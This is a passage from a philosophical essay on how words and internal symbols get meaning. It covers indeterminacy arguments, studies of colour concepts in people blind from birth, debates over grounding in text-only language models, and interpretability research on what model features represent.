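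Davidson, Quine's student, accepted indeterminacy but drew a milder conclusion. His *radical interpreter* tries to work out the truth conditions of a stranger's sentences from the circumstances in which she holds them true. If she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, it probably means that it is raining. But people hold sentences true partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. He starts by assuming that her beliefs are mostly sensible, which is known as the principle of charity. Several interpretations may still remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence keeps its truth value, as in Putnam's argument.

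Davidson thought this no more alarming than the fact that we can give the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. There are facts about temperature, and we can state them correctly on either scale as long as we do not mix the two. Likewise, there are facts about what people mean, and different interpretations are different ways of stating them.

The comparison with temperature scales works well for Rome, since the same sentences are true at the same times under both interpretations. It works less well for another of Davidson's examples, in which someone calls emeralds "blue". We can interpret her as meaning green, which makes her statement true, or blue, which makes it false. Davidson thinks that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. But the choice affects whether her statement is true, whereas changing the scale does not make a correct temperature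 reading false. With the robot whose words someone swapped, the camera gave us a reason to choose. An interpreter might have a similar reason here if they could find out what the woman sees when she looks at an emerald and what else she calls "blue".

### What carries over to internal symbols

Quine's restriction to observable behaviour has some appeal for public words, because children have to learn them from what other people visibly do, but not for internal symbols, since anyone who believes in those already accepts facts beyond observable behaviour. Still, his example applies to internal symbols even without the restriction. Fodor's own causal theory could not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, and it would be hard to use the same theory to determine whether G17 refers to Tib or to stages of Tib. The resulting indeterminacy is modest, because all the candidates are in the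 same place and a robot thinking about Tib-stages would still feed the same animal.

Putnam's proof applies directly to mentalese, because it assumes only that words name things and combine into sentences. Lewis thought it better to explain the content of thoughts first and language afterwards, but he warned that this would "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem". The "just more theory" reply does not carry over well, because the robot's camera is not a sentence, and no reinterpretation can make the doormat activate G17. If the robot had never had a camera or any other contact with the cat, only the naturalness of the things its symbols might refer to would count against the shift.

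Kripke's argument carries over most completely, because his sceptic lets us look anywhere in Mary's mind. If we find a mentalese PLUS there, he asks what makes it mean addition. Fodor's view that nobody has to interpret mentalese stops the regress from "plus" to "count" and so on. But a procedure that runs without an interpreter can still go wrong, and we need a reason to call some of its results mistakes. We can at least check uses of COW against cows, but a camera cannot detect addition. If the robot had practised only on numbers below 57, its contact with the world so far would fit quus as well as addition.

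## Whether words alone can supply meaning: blind speakers and language models

A person blind from birth can talk about red things. If her thoughts are about red, something other than sight gave them that content, most likely other people's words. Language models trained only on text are a more extreme test of whether words alone can supply meaning. Both cases look difficult for Harnad, who thinks basic symbols must connect with the senses. Someone who thinks the community fixes meaning should find them much easier to explain.

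### A blind child who could look

John Locke told a story about a blind man who thought hard about colours and announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that no explanation could make up for a missing sense. He also suggested that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" described how they feel to the touch.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind girl, for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). They found that by the age of four, she knew that physical things have colours and ideas do not, and that people can detect colours only with their eyes. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) add, in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, that she knew her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

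When someone told Kelli to look up, she reached up with her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. But she still distinguished looking from touching. If an adult told her to touch something but not look at it, she tapped it. When she was allowed to look, she explored it with her hands.

Kelli seems to have worked out from sentences and situations that looking is a way of finding out about things, and then applied the word to her own way of doing so. This fits the view that a symbol gets its meaning from its inferential role. Someone who thinks the community fixes meaning can say that the English word "look" meant the same for Kelli as for her mother, but must allow that the symbol Kelli linked to the word may have differed a little from her mother's.

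### Elephants with fur

Kim and colleagues compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with a second sighted group online. Participants saw no pictures and read the names of animals in print or Braille. They ordered animals by size and by height, sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, picked which of three animals differed most in shape, and decided whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

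The researchers tested whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". If so, blind and sighted people should agree most about whatever sighted people find easiest to describe. To measure ease of description, the researchers asked sighted participants to describe their piles and calculated a score that is higher when people use fewer words and choose the same ones.

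| Sorting by | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | How alike sighted people's descriptions were |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Colour was by far the easiest to describe, yet blind and sighted participants agreed least about it, which is the opposite of what the description theory predicts. The researchers could have distinguished every blind participant's colour sorting from a sighted person's.

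Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, and their mistakes support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, as one would expect if they were reasoning from the fact that these are mammals. Asked for the odd one out among a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted people said that sharks have skin.

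Locke could reply that blind people know about shape and texture from touch, so hearing that something is round tells them what it tells anyone else. Kim and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule this out. People may also seldom mention animals' colours, even though they could easily describe them. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but critics who analysed a large collection of film and television subtitles replied that sighted people's language does little to help people learn an animal's typical colour. That seems plausible, since people rarely need to say that polar bears are white. The study therefore shows that blind people infer a good deal, but not that they would ignore descriptions if they heard them more often.

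### Colours with a purpose

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) turned from the colours of particular things to why things have the colours they do. They asked about natural things, such as lemons, manufactured things whose colour does not affect how they work, such as cars, and those whose colour does, such as stop signs. In an early version of the work, with 20 blind and 20 sighted adults, the blind group knew fewer specific colours, but both groups made the same judgements about how likely two things of one kind were to be the same colour. They agreed, for example, that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. They also agreed about objects that were new to them.

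In a related experiment, blind and sighted people named the colour of an unfamiliar object that was one colour by day and another by night. Both groups usually gave the daytime colour, but gave the night-time colour if the object was meant for use at night.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which 19 blind and 59 sighted adults guessed how many colours objects had. The objects came in 30 pairs, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Individual blind people's guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for sighted people. Both groups gave an object more colours if having many would help it do its job. Asked about the fairy-tale book, one sighted person mentioned the colourful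 ones at home, while a blind person said that colours grab a child's attention.

Hauptman and colleagues gave the same questions to a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Its guesses correlated at 0.5 on average with those of both groups. Within pairs, the differences in its guesses matched the blind group's fairly well (0.60) but did not correlate significantly with the sighted group's (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues conclude that text contains a lot of information about how colourful things are, but that people and models probably extract it differently. GPT-4 explained its guess about the manual by writing "Most I've seen usually have a base color", but it had never seen a manual, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers.

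### What the four views make of this

This evidence is consistent with the view that inferences fix meaning, since blind adults have rich beliefs about colour that closely resemble sighted people's. However, Hauptman and colleagues report that in earlier work only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted participants did. We can count the other blind participants as mistaken only if they were thinking about the same colours as sighted people. So a blind person seems able to refer to yellow even if many of her beliefs about it are wrong, just as someone can refer to Gödel while wrongly crediting him with Schmidt's work.

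Deference to sighted people explains this well. *Consensus Paper*, a review by researchers who study abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person who wants her shirt to match her trousers. She cannot touch or smell a colour, so she has to ask someone, and she will normally accept the answer. If what she means by "red" depends on what sighted people apply it to, she can mean the same as they do without knowing what colour bananas are.

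A causal theorist can explain it too. Fodor suggested in the 1990s that people use experts much as they use instruments. The sighted friend works rather like a thermometer for the blind woman, because a red shirt causes the friend to say "red", which activates the woman's symbol.

To see where these two explanations differ, suppose that everyone who talks to a woman blind from birth always swaps "red" and "green" to trick her, and she believes them when they say that grass is "red". If deference fixes her meaning, she depends on English speakers in general, so her symbol for "red" means red and her belief about grass is false. If the causal chain fixes it, the symbol means green, because green things have been activating it through her companions. Her belief is then true, and she has only learned the wrong word for green. The first description seems right when she talks to strangers, and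 the second is not absurd when she is thinking to herself. The experiments with blind people don't show which explanation is correct.

Harnad can accommodate the results by treating RED as a combination of other symbols. A blind person might think of red as the property that people detect with their eyes and that blood and stop signs share. She has touched blood and met people with eyes, so her definition ultimately depends on things she has sensed. This answer seems reasonable, but it means that a symbol needs much less sensory contact with what it stands for than the examples of horses and zebras suggest.

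Experience still makes a difference. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018), blind people agreed with sighted people that red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* mentions an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that when people were asked to act out words silently, blind people made fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but about as many for things people pick up and use. We would expect this pattern if what someone stores with a word depends on how they have interacted with the thing, even if the word refers to the same thing for everyone.

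Blind people can hear, touch, move around and ask questions, so these studies show only that someone can understand words without one kind of experience, and leave open whether she could understand them without any.

### The octopus

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that it breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each token is after the ones before it. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these estimates:

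P(the, cat, sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the, cat)

To produce text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers like those Roads and Love used to match words with pictures. Current models then adjust the list to fit the context, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and in "a theatrical play". Training gradually changes the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions, without anyone specifying what the words are about.

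In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks, sounds or pixels, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate. The system's training data contain only one side of that relation, so they argued that it has no way to learn the other.

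Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting replies that it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on fighting it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

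Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, gives two good replies to this last step. The first, from Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson, is that most people would be useless at advising someone on a bear attack, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand English. The second adds two more islanders, C and D, who are experts on bears and talk only about fending them off with sticks. If the octopus listened to them for long enough, it could give A excellent advice without ever having come across a stick. Modern language models have in effect been trained on conversations like C and D's, and they give competent advice on many subjects. So the thought experiment does not show that a lack of grounding must lead to bad answers.

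Bender and Koller could drop that prediction and still argue that the octopus does not know what its messages are about, however well it answers. This is close to what Searle says about the Chinese room. Gubelmann thinks the worry comes from a mistaken theory. In his view, words have meaning because people follow shared norms for using them, not because each word connects to an object. He argues that the grounding problem arises only for someone who believes in a mental language whose symbols need to be connected to things, and he sees no reason to think that models have one.

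That may be a good reason not to ask how a model's mentalese gets its meaning. It is less helpful for explaining thinkers who do have internal symbols, and it doesn't settle whether the octopus's word "stick" refers to sticks. Someone who accepts Gubelmann's view of public language would still have to say whether the octopus follows the islanders' norms or only behaves as if it did.

### Words with a history

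Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form alone does not determine what a word refers to, but deny that a model receives only form. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to crawl into a pattern resembling the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern does not refer to Peano, but their student Luke does when he writes the same sentence, because the name he uses has a history that goes back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have histories of the same kind, so if the model's output continues those histories, its words refer as well.

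They also discuss Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to write messages, including the one about Peano and "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say he has joined our language community and is referring to Peano. If so, text alone can be enough for words to refer, at least when a creature with a human brain uses them.

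Someone might object that a speaker needs intentions to settle which meaning of a word she is using. If a model produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi", it is not obvious what makes "kiwi" refer to the fruit rather than the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the model's internal numbers differ for the two senses, and that the surrounding text usually settles which one is meant. This explains how an outside observer could tell the senses apart, but it is less clear whether it also explains what makes the word refer to the fruit.

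The argument is persuasive about words, but words can refer without the machine that produced them referring to anything. If someone photocopies Luke's message, "Peano" on the copy refers to Peano, but nobody supposes that the photocopier has thoughts about him. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly ask whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does. They also leave open whether a model belongs to a language community. If they are right, their argument supports the view that the community fixes the meaning of public words, but it leaves open what a model's internal states are about. Izzy is a more persuasive example than a model partly because we assume from the start that he has a mind.

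### What could ground a vector

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask about the internal states directly. They call this the *vector grounding problem*, since a model works with lists of numbers, or vectors, rather than the symbols that Harnad had in mind. As Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, explains, they distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for
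- sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement
- relational grounding connects it to other words
- communicative grounding is the way two people in conversation make sure they understand each other
- epistemic grounding connects it to stored knowledge

They think a representation is about something in the world only if it has referential grounding. For this, an internal state must carry information about something in the world through a suitable causal chain, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. Relations among words are not enough, but senses are not required. The causal chain can run through people. For example, cats affect what people write about cats, and that writing affects a language model's internal states.

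This is a function-based theory like Millikan's or Dretske's, with training in place of evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best candidate for the second condition is training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters often prefer true answers. An internal state that helped the model get facts about cats right would then have survived for that reason. More tentatively, they suggest that training on text might be enough in some narrow cases, for example when a model can match colour words such as "cyan" to the numerical codes computers use for them.

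Their account is more promising than most because it doesn't depend on whether a model resembles a person. But the difficulty from the frog example arises here too. Training on text selects whatever helps predict the next token, so the function of a state might be to track what people write after "cat" rather than to track cats. Training on ratings selects whatever pleases the raters, and a false answer that they all believe will please them as much as a true one. Where people are reliable, a state that tracks cats also tracks what people say about cats, so we can't tell from the history of selection which of the two is its function.

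Rhee agrees that any grounding must come from human dealings with the world, but he thinks a link from one word to one object is too simple. A history of use does not by itself explain how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. He suggests that a name comes with a pattern of descriptions, distinctions and corrections, and that training stores traces of this pattern in the model's numbers. He claims only derivative reference for models. His account helps describe how a model might use a name correctly, but the pattern by itself is only relations among words, and Rhee has to rely on the human history behind it to make it about a city.

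### Bypassing the problem

In December 2025, three researchers argued that language models do not solve the grounding problem even in part. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare two ways of getting from a question to an answer:

1. In the human route, someone in a certain situation, h, consults reliable writing and interprets it. This gives a set of claims, P_human(h), that a well-informed person could draw from it.
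2. In the model's route, she types a question, the model produces a string of tokens, and she interprets the string. This gives another set of claims, P_AI(h).

The model's answer is sound if every claim in it is also in the human set:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A claim outside the human set is a hallucination. If two people type the same question with different things in mind, the model's answer is guaranteed to be sound only if every claim in it is in both people's sets.

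Floridi and colleagues also draw an arrow from people directly to the world, representing experience, but none from the model. The model works only with text that people have already given a meaning, and a human reader interprets the output. In their view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. They conclude that models bypass the grounding problem by using grounding that people have already done.

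Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models have meanings because their internal states play roles like those of human concepts. Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts are themselves grounded in experience and social life, so a copy of their pattern is only a shadow of meaning. They also reject Coelho Mollo and Millière's more generous view of models, saying that any model state that tracks the world does so only because people tracked it first.

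The formalism clearly defines a sound answer, but it does not support the conclusion about grounding. The model has no arrow to the world because Floridi and colleagues did not draw one. Coelho Mollo and Millière would draw an indirect arrow through human writing, and the mathematics cannot rule this out. Borrowed grounding may also still be grounding. All of Luke's contact with Peano came through other people, as does much of blind people's contact with colour. Floridi and colleagues could answer that these people have plenty of experience of other things and are answerable to others for what they say. This difference is real but concerns the whole thinker, and Floridi and colleagues would have to explain why it matters for each symbol.

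They also argue that cameras would not help, because a model would receive only digital images, which are more representations. But the same reasoning would rule out eyes as contact with the world, since, as Rapaport often points out, a brain receives only signals from the retina.

### From internal states to words

Researchers can now examine how a language model's internal states are linked to words. They often study *features*, patterns of internal activity that a second program picks out because each tends to occur with a recognisable kind of input.

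In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found largely the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with separate features for the language of the reply. They could change each of these parts separately. Replacing the features for smallness with ones for heat made the model give the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt, and changing the language features made it give the right answer in the new language.

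This resembles a larger version of the household robot's table, with three columns of words linked to the same internal symbols. It supports the idea that a system can link different languages to shared internal states instead of translating directly between them. But the researchers examined only a few prompts closely, and they found signs that English had a special status. The result does not favour any of the four views about meaning, because a shared state for "small", *petit* and *xiǎo* could get its content from any of the sources they propose.

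Hewitt, Geirhos, Tafjord and Kim have tried adding new links. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises two of their papers from 2025. In one experiment, they worked like this:

1. They collected answers that were all a single, very terse sentence.
2. They added an invented word to the model Gemma and asked it for "a ~concept answer", where ~concept is the invented word.
3. They adjusted only the embedding of that word, leaving everything else in the model fixed, until the model gave answers like the ones they had collected.
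4. They asked the model for synonyms of the new word. One of its suggestions was "lack".
5. They asked the unchanged model for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe. It replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

Hewitt and colleagues at first thought "lack" was a failure, but it captured the terse style better than asking for a single sentence did. It also worked to some extent on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call such words machine-only synonyms. In another test, they trained a new word on incorrect answers, and the model described these answers as showing a complete lack of understanding of the question.

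The robot also learned words by adding a row to its table, and researchers have done something very similar here with a real system. The "lack" example may be less alien than it seems, since an English speaker asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing from it. The final step is a good test of whether two words have the same effect on a model. If words with the same role had the same meaning, a match would be evidence that the two words mean the same thing. The test can't show what either word refers to, because the researchers compared only prompts and replies.

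An experiment by Wu and colleagues bears more directly on contact with the world. As Floridi and colleagues describe it, the researchers gave models text or images in which they had separated information about a scene from ordinary language. A matching scene helped the models predict the right word more than word patterns alone would explain. The researchers traced this effect to a few components in the middle of the network, and disabling those components made the predictions worse. A causal theorist should welcome this result because it shows a path by which a scene can activate a word. Floridi and colleagues regard it as only a more elaborate mapping between representations.

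### Where text falls short

A system that learns only from text should do worse on features of words that people learn through their bodies. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in 2025, using existing ratings of about 4,400 English words by thousands of people. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience what it names through sight or smell, and how much what it names involves the hands or feet. The researchers asked several language models for the same ratings. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that do not involve the senses, less close on sensory features, and least close on features that involve movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's ratings on visual features.

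This is evidence that experience contributes something that text does not fully convey, as Harnad would expect. But we would also expect it if meaning came entirely from the community. Someone who has never smelled a durian may rate the word "durian" inaccurately for smell and still use it to refer to durians. The blind participants who attributed fur to elephants were in much the same position. Ratings measure how much a person or model knows about a thing, and the views differ on whether thinking about the thing requires that knowledge.

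### What a label on a feature tells us

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active in stories about con artists and labels it "deception". McDermott would advise her to call it F88 until she knows what it does. The feature might respond to the word "lie", to crime fiction, to false sentences, or to the model's own attempts to mislead someone. Each possibility predicts different results, so she can test which is right.

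| Test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Use the label to predict when the feature is active in new text | The label covers more than the examples that suggested it |
| Try cases where rival labels disagree | The feature does not just respond to a word or a topic |
| Strengthen or suppress the feature | It affects what the model does in the way the label suggests |

Labels often fail these tests. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for more than 300,000 individual units in an older model, then use each label to predict when its unit would be active. A little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is perfect. Jing Huang and colleagues then examined some of the labels that had seemed most reliable and found many errors, and little evidence that the units influenced the model's behaviour as the labels implied.

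Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a similar problem with programs meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a sentence as true. A detector trained on ordinary statements did badly on negative ones, such as sentences saying that a city is not in a certain country. The detector was evidently picking up something other than truth, although "truth" would have seemed a good label before the test on negative statements.

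Other labels do much better. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a feature that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, even though they had found it using text alone. When they raised its activity far above its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. A label that passes tests like these is useful for predicting or changing what a model does. If F88 became active whenever a model misled someone, and suppressing it made the model honest, it would be reasonable to call it "deception" for that purpose.

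Still, the label may leave open what the feature refers to. For example, a feature labelled "cat" in a model that has only received text might be active for "cat", *chat* and "the animal that purred on the sofa", and strengthening it might make the model write about cats. We should expect this whether the feature stands for cats or for *text about cats*. Fodor faced the same problem in explaining why a symbol refers to cows and not to the patterns they cast on the retina. If the model had a camera, a researcher could check whether the feature responds to a cat that nobody has written about. If it did, she could reject *text about cats*, but the feature could still stand for undetached cat parts, which are present whenever a cat is.
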